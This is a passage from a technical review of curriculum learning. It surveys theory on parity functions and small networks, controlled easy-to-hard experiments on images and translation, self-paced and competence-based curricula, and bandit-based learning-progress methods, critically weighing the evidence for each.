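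Moving the clouds up to three times further from the centre made the examples easier. In the curriculum, this factor fell steadily from three to one over the first 1,000 of 10,000 training steps. One control used the same mixture of easy and hard examples in random order, so comparing it with the curriculum tests the effect of order. Another control used only hard examples.

The outcome depended on the noise:

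- At low noise, the curriculum learned faster and reached a lower loss, but covered slightly fewer clouds. Strong early signals committed the network to the nearest minimum, even when it was a bad one.
- At intermediate noise, it had the greatest advantage. It learned faster, ended with a lower loss and covered more of the clouds.
- At high noise, no order did much better than chance.

A separate test placed three of the four units correctly and varied the starting direction of the fourth. The curriculum led the fourth unit to the missing cloud from a much wider range of starting directions than random order did.

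Sarao Mannelli and colleagues found that the benefit of the curriculum shrinks as the network grows and eventually disappears, because a large network is likely to start with enough well-placed units. They offer this as one reason why curricula often do little for deep networks. As a rough illustration of the effect of size, suppose each hidden unit settles on one of the four clouds at random. Four units cover all the clouds about 9% of the time, ten units about 78% and twenty about 99%. The image experiments of Weinshall and colleagues also fit the finding that larger networks benefit less. With a curriculum, networks with 4,557 and about 1.2 million parameters both learned faster, but only the smaller one ended at a higher accuracy.

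These results come from numerically solving equations that assume a very large number of input dimensions and that each example is used once. They predict both faster learning and better final accuracy, but only for networks that are small relative to the task. They do not show whether a language model is small relative to a hard reasoning problem.

### Parity functions

The strongest proofs concern parity functions. Each input is a string of d bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The learner does not know which k bits matter, and with d = 100 and k = 20 there are about 5 × 10²⁰ possible sets.

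Suppose the label is y = x₁x₂x₃ and there are ten bits. If every bit is +1 or −1 with equal probability, y is uncorrelated with each individual bit and with every pair of bits. A learner that has found two of the three relevant bits gets no sign that it is close. Now suppose each bit is +1 with probability 0.9, so that its average is μ = 0.8. When x₁ is +1 the label averages 0.64, and when x₁ is −1 it averages −0.64. Changing x₄, which is irrelevant, leaves the average label at 0.51. The covariance between the label and a relevant bit is

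μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1)

which here is 0.64 − 0.41 = 0.23. For an irrelevant bit it is zero, so the first gradients can pick out the three bits that matter.

Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, turned this into a two-stage curriculum in which the network trains first on inputs biased towards +1, then on uniform inputs. The biased inputs reveal which bits matter, but almost none of them have an even mix of +1 and −1, so a network trained only on them does poorly on uniform inputs. They proved that, with both stages, a two-layer network can learn any parity with an even number of relevant bits using computation polynomial in d, roughly d³k⁸ in their better bound. Without the biased stage, gradient methods with limited precision need computation exponential in k. The proof assumes the layers are trained one at a time from special initial weights,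 and the better bound also needs an unusual loss.

Ordinary training of both layers showed the same behaviour. With 100 bits, 20 of them relevant, the curriculum network learned the function within 16,000 epochs, while the network trained only on uniform inputs had learned nothing after 25,000. The curriculum network's error on uniform inputs stayed at one half, the same as guessing, throughout the biased stage, so an evaluation during that stage would have shown no benefit. The error fell quickly afterwards.

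The two networks trained on different data, so this comparison mixes the effect of order with the effect of the data's composition. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) uses the same dataset for both conditions. A small fraction ρ of its inputs are "sparse", meaning that most of their bits are +1. The curriculum trains on the sparse inputs first and then on everything. If ρ is below d⁻⁴ and at least six bits are relevant, the network trained with the curriculum needs about d steps, while a network of similar size trained without it needs at least about d² steps. The result again relies on training one layer at a time, and the lower bound applies to gradient descent with added noise.

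The theorem concerns the number of training steps, not the amount of data. With 100 bits, d⁻⁴ is one in 100 million, so the learner would need an enormous dataset to find enough sparse examples. The curriculum also trains on sparse examples far more often than the baseline in the same number of steps, and the theorem does not cover a baseline that sees equally many sparse examples in random order. In simulations by Abbe and colleagues, with five relevant bits and all layers trained together, the curriculum greatly reduced the number of steps when sparse examples were rare. When sparse examples made up half the data, the curriculum was slower than ordinary training. That suggests much of the gain comes from seeing enough sparse examples, rather than from seeing them first.

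Easy examples can also mislead a network when the target function is built from parities. Cornacchia and Mossel define a "Hamming mixture", a function that is the parity of one set of bits when few bits are +1 and of a completely different set otherwise. Training on inputs with few +1 bits then teaches the network the wrong set for most uniformly random inputs. They prove that for any curriculum with a fixed number of stages, some Hamming mixture exists that gradient descent with added noise cannot learn in a reasonable number of steps. They conjecture that a curriculum that changes the inputs gradually would succeed.

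### Worked steps and sparse rewards

Recent theory applies the same idea to step-by-step reasoning, where an easier problem can be a hard problem with part of the answer filled in. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) gives an example in which revealing one bit turns a parity of three unknown bits into a parity of two. For sequences of length L, this reduces the number of examples needed from at least about L² to about L, or from 10,000 to 100 at length 100 if constants are ignored. The calculation assumes that the network learns each parity separately.

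In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), the model creates its own intermediate answers. In phase k, it learns the parity of the first k bits and stores it as a vector that later phases can read. Phase k + 1 then only has to combine that vector with one new bit, so each phase is a two-input problem. The theoretical argument assumes the stored vector matches the earlier parity perfectly. In experiments on parities, the method clearly beat a curriculum that changed only the data.

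Sparse rewards make this kind of decomposition more valuable. In the earlier example of ten two-way choices, a learner that masters one step at a time has a one-in-two chance of guessing each new step, instead of a one-in-1,024 chance of guessing the whole sequence. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) gives conditions under which a step-by-step curriculum exponentially reduces the number of samples a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, needs when it learns from its own attempts and receives feedback only on the outcome. E2H Reasoner, an adaptive method for language models, also comes with a theorem about the number of samples needed.

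*Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula* (2026) uses the physics of slowly changing systems to analyze how fast a curriculum should change the task. The policy stays close to the best one for each intermediate task if the task changes extremely slowly, but with faster changes it lags behind and learning becomes less efficient. When changes are fairly slow, the main part of this inefficiency depends on a measure of distance between tasks, which is larger where the effects of the policy's choices last longer. This implies a curriculum should change the task more slowly in those regions, rather than raise difficulty at a constant rate.

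## Controlled experiments on fixed easy-to-hard orders

The theory predicts that easy-to-hard training often saves time and sometimes improves the end result. Since 2009 researchers have tested both predictions by ranking the examples before training and comparing that order with uniform sampling. The early experiments found gains in speed and accuracy. The largest later study, which had stricter controls, found gains only when training was very short or many labels were wrong.

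### Shapes and vocabulary

The best-known experiment by Bengio and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers to classify shapes in synthetic 32 × 32 pixel greyscale images. The general training set contained rectangles, ellipses and triangles, while an easier set contained only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. The network trained on the easier set until a chosen "switch epoch" and then on the general set. Training ended after 256 epochs or when the error on held-out images stopped falling. Bengio and colleagues tried switch epochs of 0 (no curriculum) and the powers of two up to 128, with 20 random starts for each.

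The error on general shapes was lowest with the latest switch tested, halfway through the allowed training time. The curriculum network had seen more distinct images than the baseline, so Bengio and colleagues also trained a network on easy and general shapes mixed together. This network's error was significantly higher than the best curriculum's and about the same as that of a curriculum that switched after 16 epochs. Training on easy shapes alone gave poor results. The extra images therefore cannot explain the whole gain, which points to an order effect. Bengio and colleagues chose the learning rate and network size that suited the baseline best, so tuning did not favour the curriculum.

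Their second experiment trained a language model to rank candidates for the last word in a five-word window of Wikipedia text. The first pass through the text used only windows made up of the 5,000 most common words, and each later pass added 5,000 more, up to 20,000. The baseline used all 20,000 words throughout. The curriculum model did worse at first because the test included words not yet in its training vocabulary. It overtook the baseline after about a billion updates, shortly after the vocabulary reached full size. The final average logarithm of the correct word's rank was 2.78 with the curriculum and 2.83 without it. If these are natural logarithms, the curriculum model's typical rank was about 5% better. The experiment had no random curriculum, so it does not show whether common words had to come first or whether any gradual growth of the training set would have worked as well.

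*An Empirical Comparison of Syllabuses for Curriculum Learning* (2018) argues that these experiments do not clearly separate curriculum learning from transfer learning, in which a model trains on one task and reuses what it learned on another. Bengio and colleagues themselves describe a curriculum as a special form of transfer learning. In their shape experiment, they built a separate, simpler dataset by hand. Most later image experiments sorted a single existing dataset by difficulty, so they tested a somewhat different idea.

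### Learning to execute programs

Zaremba and Sutskever (2014), in *Learning to Execute*, trained a recurrent network to read a short Python program one character at a time and write the number that the program would print. Two settings controlled difficulty: the number of digits in the integers (length) and the number of operations combined with one another (nesting). They compared four ways of reaching a target difficulty. With a target of length 4 and nesting 3, these work as follows:

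- **Baseline:** every training program has length 4 and nesting 3.
- **Naive curriculum:** training starts at length 1 and nesting 1. When progress stops, length goes up by one. Once length 4 is finished, nesting goes up by one and length returns to 1, so there are 12 stages.
- **Mixed:** each program gets a random length from 1 to 4 and a random nesting from 1 to 3, so about one program in 12 has the target difficulty.
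- **Combined:** each program comes from either the naive or the mixed strategy.

The naive curriculum sometimes did worse than the baseline. The combined strategy beat the baseline at every difficulty level tested, and on program execution it also beat the naive and mixed strategies at every level. On a separate task, repeating a string of digits, the mixed and combined strategies beat both the baseline and the naive curriculum, but neither was consistently better than the other.

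A network trained with the combined strategy predicted 99% of characters correctly when adding nine-digit numbers, given the correct earlier digits of each answer. If errors were independent, about 90% of ten-digit answers would be entirely correct.

Zaremba and Sutskever suggest that the naive curriculum failed because of how the network uses its memory. A network trained to add only five-digit numbers gains nothing by keeping any memory free, so it spreads those digits over all of it. When six-digit numbers arrive, it has to reorganize what it has learned. Including a few hard examples from the start would prevent this. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by examining the network's memory.

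Much of the gain in these experiments comes from the mix of difficulty levels in the training data, not their order. The mixed strategy, which has no order, beat training on hard examples alone in the digit-repetition task. The combined strategy's advantage over the mixed one may reflect order, but the two also contain different proportions of each difficulty level. The test programs were at the target difficulty, so the results do not show whether a curriculum helps on programs harder than any in training.

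### Curricula for image classifiers

Hacohen and Weinshall ran six tests on image classification. The smallest used 3,000 images of five kinds of small mammal. Others used a set of cat photographs or the full CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 collections, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Four tests used a moderate-sized network, with the learning rate tuned separately for each condition. The other two used a larger, more competitive network from the VGG family, with a slightly lower learning rate and a pacing function meant to make retuning unnecessary.

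In all six of Hacohen and Weinshall's experiments, networks trained with a curriculum learned faster and reached higher final accuracy than networks trained with uniform sampling. On the small-mammal images, which they ran 50 times, a curriculum that added examples in random order did about as well as uniform sampling. The advantage therefore came from the difficulty ranking rather than from the growing training set. It was larger on harder tasks and smaller with the VGG network. Hacohen and Weinshall suggest that in an easy task each random batch already contains enough easy examples.

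Most of the benefit came early in training. A simpler schedule, which trained on a fixed share of the easiest images and then switched to the whole dataset, did nearly as well as one that added images in many steps. Final accuracy was similar whether the difficulty scores came from a network pretrained on other images or from an earlier run of the same network. Scoring with the same network requires training it fully once before the curriculum can start, so the faster learning may not save time overall.

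Hacohen and Weinshall also looked for signs that a curriculum leads to a different end point. In a network that had already trained without a curriculum, they computed the average gradient on the 250 easiest images. It was far from the average gradient on the whole training set, while the gradient on a random subset was close to it. They conclude that a curriculum steers the network towards different local minima. But the measurement comes from one stage of one network's training and does not show which minimum is better.

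Their theory defines the utility of an example as e^(−loss), which is close to 1 when the model fits the example well and close to 0 when it fits badly. If a curriculum gives example i the weight pᵢ, the objective becomes

U_p(w) = U(w) + Cov(U_w, p)

U(w) is the utility when all examples have equal weight. The covariance is large when a model with parameters w fits the heavily weighted examples better than the rest. If the best parameters also have the largest covariance, they remain the best under a curriculum, and the gap in utility between them and other parameters grows. Ordinary training minimizes average loss rather than maximizing this utility. The result also concerns one fixed set of weights, so it does not by itself show that moving from easy to hard helps. Wang and colleagues add that it is very hard to verify whether a curriculum has the required correlation with the best model.

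### A search over 180 pacing functions

Wu and colleagues trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to find out when the order of training examples matters. They first measured the order in which networks learn examples under uniform sampling, which earlier studies had largely not examined. For each image in CIFAR-10, they recorded the epoch after which the network never misclassified it again, and they repeated this for 142 combinations of network design and training method.

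The order in which networks learned the examples was highly consistent among convolutional networks, the usual type for images, and less consistent between those and simpler fully connected networks. Wu and colleagues call this order an implicit curriculum. It fits Rohde and Plaut's argument that networks learn simple regularities first even from mixed data. An easy-to-hard schedule may then add little, because the network would learn the examples in roughly that order anyway.

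Wu and colleagues compared several difficulty scores, which agreed closely, and chose one that measures how reliably a network classifies an image correctly after training on other images. They tested 180 pacing functions, combining six families of curves with five starting shares of the data, from 0.25% to 80%, and six settings for when training reaches the full dataset. They ran each function with the images ordered easiest first, hardest first and randomly, with three random starts, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

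The size of this search creates a statistical problem. Suppose a network's accuracy varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. An average of three runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.12 points. If 180 schedules have no effect at all, the best of their 180 averages will still be about 0.3 points above the true mean by luck. Wu and colleagues therefore trained 540 networks with uniform sampling and computed three baselines:

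1. the average of all 540 runs
2. the best average among 180 groups of three runs
3. the average of the three best runs

Many schedules, including hardest-first and random ones, beat the average of standard training runs, but none was significantly better than baselines that accounted for the search over schedules. With 100 epochs of training, easiest-first, hardest-first and random orders gave almost the same accuracy, and a random curriculum had the best average on CIFAR-10. Any small benefit therefore came from the growth of the training set, not from the ranking of examples. Hardest-first training did change which images the networks learned early, so the order of learning can change without much effect on final accuracy.

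These results conflict with those of Hacohen and Weinshall, whose curriculum beat a random curriculum. Hacohen and Weinshall tuned the learning rate separately for the random curriculum too, so a larger hyperparameter search for their curriculum does not easily explain the gap. Wu and colleagues used a much larger network, ResNet-50, and larger networks gain less from curricula in the theory of Sarao Mannelli and colleagues. Wu and colleagues also used the same learning-rate schedule for every order, which Hacohen and Weinshall would consider unfair to curricula. Testing many pacing functions partly makes up for this, since a change of pace can substitute for a change of learning rate. Wu and colleagues did not repeat the small-mammal experiment, so the cause of the disagreement remains unclear.

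### Short training and wrong labels

Wu and colleagues then cut the training time. Curricula still gave no benefit at 17,600 updates (50 epochs). Easiest-first training beat uniform sampling at 1,760 updates (five epochs), and by a larger margin at 352 updates (one epoch). Hardest-first training did not help. At 352 updates the random curriculum also consistently beat uniform sampling, so part of the easiest-first gain at that length came from training repeatedly on a smaller set.

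These gains reflect faster learning, since they vanished when training ran longer. The comparison also does not separate the effect of order from the effect of how often each image was shown. Many of the best schedules for 352 updates started with a small share of the images and kept the set small for much of the run, so the network saw easy images several times and some hard ones rarely or never. Uniform sampling showed it nearly every image once.

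In another test, Wu and colleagues shuffled the labels of 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the images in CIFAR-100 and recomputed the difficulty scores. Easiest-first training beat every alternative by a large margin at all four noise levels. A mislabelled image usually gets a high difficulty score, because a network trained on other images will predict a different label. Sorting from easy to hard therefore puts most of the mislabelled images last.

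The best schedules at 20% and 60% noise left out the noisy data throughout training. They could do this because the search included starting shares of 80% and 40%, which match the correctly labelled share at those noise levels, and some pacing functions that never reached the full dataset. The search had no starting share of 60%, so it could not test the same strategy at 40% noise. Leaving out bad examples is a composition effect, and these schedules do not meet the 2009 definition because training does not end on the full dataset.

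Bengio and colleagues had seen a small version of this effect in 2009. They trained a simple linear classifier on 50 points from two overlapping groups. Its error was 17.1% when trained on all kinds of points, and 16.3% when trained only on points that the ideal classifier would get right. They noted that this experiment did not involve a curriculum.

The pattern also held on photographs of food. On a dataset of 75,000 images, Wu and colleagues found a significant gain from curricula with five epochs of training but not with 100. Curricula also helped on a related set of 310,000 images with noisy labels, but that evidence is weaker because they ran each schedule only once.

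### How far the image results carry over

Wu and colleagues chose short training and noisy labels partly to imitate the training of large language models, which may be trained on most of their text only once and whose data is less clean than standard image collections. They describe curricula as standard practice for such models, citing GPT-3 and T5. But the practice they cite is non-uniform mixing, or drawing on some sources of text more heavily than others, which need not involve difficulty. They warn against applying their conclusions to tasks that differ from the ones they tested.

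In the image experiments, uniform sampling already includes easy examples, whereas the baseline in Zaremba and Sutskever's experiments saw only programs of the target difficulty, so adding easier ones could make a hard task learnable. Easier problems may also make learning possible in reinforcement learning with sparse rewards. A curriculum's failure to help on images is therefore weak evidence that it would fail in these cases.

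Experiments on translation test more directly whether the image results hold for text. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Exploration of Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German-to-English system on about 150,000 sentence pairs from TED talks. They used ten difficulty scores, based on sentence length, word rarity and the confidence of a simpler translation model. For each score, they divided the data into five difficulty groups and tried five schedules, such as adding harder groups one at a time or starting with the hardest. With two learning rates, this gave 100 curricula. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which is higher when a system's output more closely matches human translations.

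Zhang and colleagues found that only 20 of the 100 curricula finished training earlier than the baseline without losing more than half a BLEU point. Nearly half took longer than the baseline. The table shows how strongly the results depended on the details. Each cell gives training time in thousands of batches, followed by the BLEU score.

| Difficulty score and schedule | Learning rate 0.0002 | Learning rate 0.0008 |
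|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 73; 28.1 | 79; 29.95 |
| Model confidence, easiest first | 56; 27.0 | 59; 30.1 |
| Model confidence, easiest first, then extra hard examples | 59; 28.4 | 48; 28.3 |
| Average rarity of German words, hardest first | 69; 28.5 | 51; 30.0 |
| English sentence length, easiest first | 151; 27.6 | 101; 29.0 |

At each of the two learning rates, 10 of the 50 combinations of score and schedule met the standard. Two combinations met it at both rates, which is the overlap expected if the successes at each rate were random. The study therefore gives little evidence that a combination that works at one learning rate will work at another. Five of the 20 successes came from the plain easiest-first schedule and four from its reverse. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much results varied between repeated runs, so some of the 20 may be due to luck.

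The confidence score requires training a separate translation model, and Zhang and colleagues say that the time this takes may cancel the time saved. The score was also not clearly better than simple word counts. Of the 30 curricula based on sentence length, 10 finished earlier than the baseline, but only one of those did so without losing more than half a BLEU point.

In translation, as in the image experiments, an advantage early in training often did not last. At the lower learning rate, many curricula were ahead of the baseline after seven checkpoints but were no longer ahead by the end. One earlier study found that ordering by sentence length and word frequency improved translation, but it trained for only one epoch.

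### What surveys of published successes can show

Two surveys collect many more positive results than these controlled studies do. Wang and colleagues cite a translation system that needed up to 70% less training time with a curriculum, and robot-control problems that a learner could not solve without one. Soviany and colleagues cover nearly 200 works in vision, language, speech, medicine and reinforcement learning, and describe curricula as consistently successful. These surveys are good evidence that curricula can help in many kinds of task. Wang and colleagues identify two uses of curricula, guiding a model through a hard task and reducing the influence of noisy data. The second use fits what Wu and colleagues found with wrong labels.

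The surveys cannot show how often a curriculum helps, because researchers are more likely to publish a success than a failure. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, 20 of 100 curricula succeeded, so a researcher who picked ten of them at random would have about a 90% chance of including at least one success. A paper that reported only a success would be accurate, but its readers would not learn that most attempts had failed. The studies in the surveys also use different datasets, baselines and measures of success, and Wang and colleagues list the lack of a common benchmark as an open problem.

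Soviany and colleagues note that curricula have not entered mainstream practice despite published successes, and they wrote their survey partly to popularize the approach. Wu and colleagues see the lack of adoption in image classification as consistent with their finding that curricula bring little benefit there. The two surveys also include many methods whose order is not fixed in advance, such as self-paced learning, which ranks examples by the learner's current performance. On the small-mammal images, Hacohen and Weinshall found that ranking examples this way lowered accuracy throughout training, while a fixed ranking raised it.

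## Experiments with curricula paced by the learner's own progress

A fixed schedule requires ranking examples by difficulty before training starts. This ranking can take a lot of work, and examples that look easy to people are not always easy for a model. Several methods from the 2010s therefore choose the next training examples based on the learner's current state.

### Self-paced learning

Kumar, Packer and Koller (2010), in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, proposed an objective that chooses the model and its training examples together. It has two sets of unknowns, the model's parameters w and a weight vᵢ between 0 and 1 for each example. Apart from the usual penalty on large parameters, training minimizes

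Σ vᵢ·Lᵢ(w) − λ·Σ vᵢ

Here Lᵢ(w) is the model's loss on example i. The first term alone would be smallest with every weight at zero, so the second term lowers the total for each example included. Example i contributes vᵢ·(Lᵢ − λ), which is negative if its loss is below λ and positive if it is above. The total is therefore smallest when the model trains only on examples with loss below λ (vᵢ = 1) and leaves out the rest (vᵢ = 0).

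The algorithm alternates between the two sets of unknowns:

1. Hold the model fixed and select every example with a loss below λ.
2. Hold the selection fixed and train the model on it.
3. Raise λ and repeat until the selection covers the whole training set and the objective stops improving.

Suppose four examples have losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 2.0. With λ at 0.6, the model trains on the first two. Raising λ to 1.0 adds the third, and raising it to 2.5 adds the last. In real training, the losses change after every round, so an example can drop out if its loss rises above λ. A self-paced schedule can therefore violate the 2009 definition of a curriculum, under which no example's weight ever falls.

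Kumar and colleagues tested the method on models with hidden variables. For example, a photograph may be labeled "deer" with no record of where the deer is, so the model has to guess the location while it learns what deer look like. A bad early guess can leave the standard algorithm stuck in a poor local minimum. The table compares the two methods on four tasks.

| Task | Standard time | Self-paced time | Result on test data |
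|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping nouns that refer to the same thing | 1,183 s | 1,080 s | Loss fell from 15.38 to 14.91 on one measure and from 34.10 to 33.93 on another |
| Finding patterns in DNA | 824 s | 1,287 s | Error fell from 35.4% to 30.8% for one protein and changed by at most 0.6 points for the other four |
| Telling apart pairs of handwritten digits | 18 min | 53 min | Better for one of four pairs, the same for the rest |
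| Recognising mammals in photographs | 362 s | 482 s | Error fell from 16.9% to 15.4% |

The DNA task gives the clearest evidence that self-paced learning reaches a better final solution. The standard algorithm got stuck at 50% error in 18 of 100 runs, compared with only one run for self-paced learning. The evidence from photographs is much weaker, because each test set had only about 27 images and self-paced learning got just one more image right in two of the five test sets. Self-paced learning was also slower on three of the four tasks.

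Both methods end by running the same algorithm on all the data, so the gains come from the starting point of that last stage. This fits the idea of a curriculum as a continuation method. However, Kumar and colleagues did not test a random curriculum, so their results do not show whether the low-loss examples had to come first.

### Repeating what the model already knows

A model that picks the examples it fits best may keep picking the same kind. Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Paced Learning with Diversity*, illustrate this with a detector for rock-climbing videos. If its first examples show people climbing boulders outdoors, similar videos soon have the lowest losses, so the threshold rule selects more of them and adds easy videos of indoor climbing walls only later.

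Their remedy sorts the examples into groups of similar ones and adds a second reward to the objective. If n examples from a group are in use, the reward is γ·√n, where γ sets its strength. The first example from a group earns γ, the second adds only 0.41γ and the third 0.32γ. The i-th easiest example in a group therefore enters if its loss is below

λ + γ/(√i + √(i−1))

With λ = 0.6 and γ = 0.4, this threshold is 1.0 for the easiest example in each group and about 0.77 for the second easiest. If the examples with losses of 0.2 and 0.5 share a group and the other two are each in their own group, the example with a loss of 0.9 enters immediately, whereas the plain rule would leave it out until λ had risen.

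Jiang and colleagues tested self-paced learning and its diverse version on detecting 20 kinds of event in about 25,000 videos, with ten positive training examples per event. They measured mean average precision, which is higher when the correct videos rank nearer the top. Standard training scored 8.3 out of 100, self-paced learning 8.6 ± 0.42 and the diverse version 9.8 ± 0.45, averaged over ten random starts. Plain self-paced learning was no clear improvement. Wang and colleagues cite a 45.8% gain from a curriculum on this kind of task, which matches the best of the ten diverse runs (12.1 against 8.3), but the diverse version's average gain was about 18%.

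On two smaller sets of action videos, the diverse version beat standard training by 8.5 and 2.5 points. Some of the gain may come from which videos were used rather than their order, because Jiang and colleagues suggest that leaving out some videos can produce a better detector.

Another fix is to give the learner outside information. *Self-Paced Curriculum Learning* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2015) keeps the self-paced objective but restricts the example weights, for instance by giving each example a difficulty value and capping the total difficulty of the selection. Examples that a person ranks as easier get lower values, so they tend to enter earlier, though the learner's losses can still change the order. On a video search task, a fixed curriculum scored 10.1, self-paced learning 10.8 and the combination 12.9.

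The combination also recovered a 40 × 40 table of numbers with two fifths of its entries corrupted. Its error was 0.07, compared with 0.26 for self-paced learning alone and 9.39 for the standard method. But Jiang and colleagues had based the curriculum on how badly each entry was corrupted, which is rarely known for real data.

MentorNet (2018) replaces the threshold with a second neural network that weights the training examples for the main network. Soviany and colleagues cite it as an example of learning under a teacher network.

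### A loss that ignores outliers

Meng, Zhao and Jiang (2015), in *What Objective Does Self-paced Learning Indeed Optimize?*, showed that the threshold rule amounts to changing the loss function. After the best choice of vᵢ, example i contributes either Lᵢ − λ or 0, whichever is lower. This equals min(Lᵢ, λ) − λ. Since λ is fixed during each round, the alternating algorithm is minimizing

Σ min(Lᵢ, λ)

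which is the ordinary loss with a cap. At λ = 1.0, the four losses in the earlier example count as 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. The capped example has no gradient, so a small change in its loss has no effect on the model. Statisticians use losses of this shape to limit the influence of outliers, such as mislabelled examples. A later paper, *On Convergence Property of Implicit Self-paced Objective* (2017), proved under weak conditions that the procedure converges to critical points, where the gradient is zero, of the self-paced problem.

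Some of the gains from self-paced learning therefore come from robustness to noise, much like the gains Wu and colleagues found when they shuffled labels. These gains depend on leaving examples out. Once λ is high enough to include every example, the cap on each example's loss no longer affects the objective, and self-paced learning can help only by providing a better starting point.

The cap can also fail on noisy data. Meng and colleagues trained detectors for 239 concepts on 91,223 videos, with labels taken automatically from titles and descriptions. Mean average precision was 0.469 with standard training and 0.414 with self-paced learning. It rose to 0.533 when they added a prior ranking of groups of videos by label reliability. They explain that the capped loss is non-convex and can lead to poor local minima. The current model determines which examples are treated as outliers, so if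 it starts out wrong, training may discard good examples and keep bad ones.

### Competence-based curricula

Platanios, Stretcu and colleagues (2019), in *Competence-based Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, define competence c(t) as the share of the training data that the learner may use at step t. They rank the sentences by difficulty and convert each rank to a number between 0 and 1. A sentence is eligible if that number is no greater than c(t), and each batch is a random draw from the eligible sentences. They tried two competence functions, a straight line and

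c(t) = min(1, √(t·(1 − c₀²)/T + c₀²))

Here c₀ is the starting share, 1% in every experiment, and T is the step at which all the data becomes available. With T = 20,000, the square-root function gives the learner 50% of the data at step 5,000, and the straight line gives it 26%. The square-root function adds data more slowly as the eligible set grows. Platanios and colleagues chose it because each new sentence is less likely to be drawn from a larger set, so the learner needs more time to learn from new sentences.

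The competence function depends only on the step number, so it is a fixed pacing function and does not measure the learner's competence. Its only link to the learner is T, which Platanios and colleagues set to the step at which a baseline model had reached about 90% of its final score. Finding T that way requires a training run without a curriculum, and the reported time savings do not account for that run.

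They compared the curricula with uniform sampling on three language pairs, with datasets ranging from 133,000 to 4.5 million sentence pairs. The table shows BLEU scores for the curriculum that used the square-root function and ranked sentences by the rarity of their words. The last column gives the share of the baseline's training time that the curriculum needed to match the baseline's final score.

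| Network and languages | Uniform sampling | Uniform sampling, learning-rate schedule | Curriculum | Time to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, English–Vietnamese | 26.27 | – | 26.87 | 57% |
| Recurrent, French–English | 31.15 | – | 31.57 | 73% |
| Recurrent, English–German | 26.53 | – | 26.62 | 83% |
| Transformer, English–Vietnamese | 28.06 | 29.77 | 29.81 | 31% |
| Transformer, French–English | 34.05 | 34.88 | 35.83 | 39% |
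| Transformer, English–German | – | 27.95 | 30.16 | 55% |

Transformers gained much more than recurrent networks did, but part of that gain depends on a weak baseline. Transformers usually train with a learning rate that rises and then falls, and the first baseline for the two smaller datasets had no such schedule. Adding it to the baseline cut the curriculum's advantage from 1.75 points to 0.04 on English–Vietnamese and from 1.78 to 0.95 on French–English. On English–German, the largest dataset, the curriculum still scored 2.2 points higher than a baseline with the schedule.

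These results are better than those of Zhang and colleagues, who used recurrent networks. Platanios and colleagues also found small gains with recurrent networks. They did not test a curriculum with a random ranking, however, so the gain on English–German may come partly from the growing dataset rather than from the ranking.

### Learning progress

Another approach trains the learner on whichever task it is improving at fastest, so the tasks don't need to be ranked by difficulty. A bandit algorithm finds that task. It is named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to divide the plays between trying each machine and using the one that has paid best. Here each task is a machine and the payout is the learner's progress. The payouts change as the learner improves, so the algorithm has to keep checking every task.

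Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, compared several measures of progress. The simplest, prediction gain, is the drop in loss on a batch after the network trains on it:

gain = L(x, θ) − L(x, θ′)

where θ and θ′ are the parameters before and after the update. If the loss on one task falls from 1.20 to 1.10 and the loss on a much harder one falls from 4.00 to 3.99, the bandit becomes more likely to pick the first. Once the network has mastered a task, its gain approaches zero and the bandit moves on. Prediction gain has a bias, since the network has just trained on the batch that measures its progress. Between two tasks with equal true progress, it favours the one with more variable gradients. Measuring the gain on a fresh batch removes the bias but adds noise. Other measures tracked how much information the network's weights had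 gained.

In one test, a network had to repeat a string of bits a given number of times. String length and number of repeats each ran from 1 to 13, which gave 169 tasks. The target was the hardest task, and networks trained only on it learned nothing. Networks whose tasks were chosen using the best progress measure reached the target about twice as fast as networks trained on tasks sampled uniformly from all 169. They trained first on short strings with many repeats and then on long strings with few, an order that nobody had specified. Three other progress measures did much worse than uniform sampling.

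Graves and colleagues ran each condition ten times on a set of 20 question-answering tasks. Networks trained with prediction gain learned faster and learned more tasks than those trained with uniform sampling, but most other measures did no better than uniform sampling or did worse. They call uniform sampling "a surprisingly strong benchmark" and suggest that the tasks on which a network is improving fastest dominate its gradients even when tasks are sampled uniformly. This would be another form of the implicit curriculum that Wu and colleagues later measured in image classifiers.

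Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, developed a similar method at the same time and extended it to reinforcement learning. Their bandit picks tasks by the absolute slope of the learning curve. If accuracy on two-digit addition rises from 60% to 70% while accuracy on one-digit addition falls from 99% to 93%, the bandit gives both tasks more practice than a task whose accuracy is flat. Using the absolute slope protects against forgetting, and it improved almost every version of the algorithm.

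The method beat both uniform sampling and Zaremba and Sutskever's combined strategy at adding numbers of up to nine digits. When the two numbers could differ in length, a hand-made curriculum was hard to beat and uniform sampling was competitive. Matiisen and colleagues also trained an agent in Minecraft to cross rooms divided by walls and lava, on five levels that ranged from one room to four. An agent trained only on the last level made no progress, and one trained on a uniform mix of levels learned slowly. The bandit did about as well as a curriculum they had tuned by hand. Each result comes from only three runs.

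In both studies, training only on the hardest task failed while training on a uniform mix of tasks made progress, so including easier tasks was a large part of the benefit. The bandit changed both the order of the tasks and how often each appeared. Neither study trained a second network on the bandit's choices in shuffled order, so the size of any order effect is unknown.

With sparse rewards, a bandit guided only by the slope of the learning curve also cannot distinguish tasks that the learner always fails from tasks it has mastered, because both have flat curves. *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) proposes an algorithm that favours tasks the learner is ready to learn but has not yet mastered. On decimal addition, it needed significantly fewer examples than learning-progress methods. On a set of maze tasks with obstacles, an agent guided by learning progress never earned a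 positive return.

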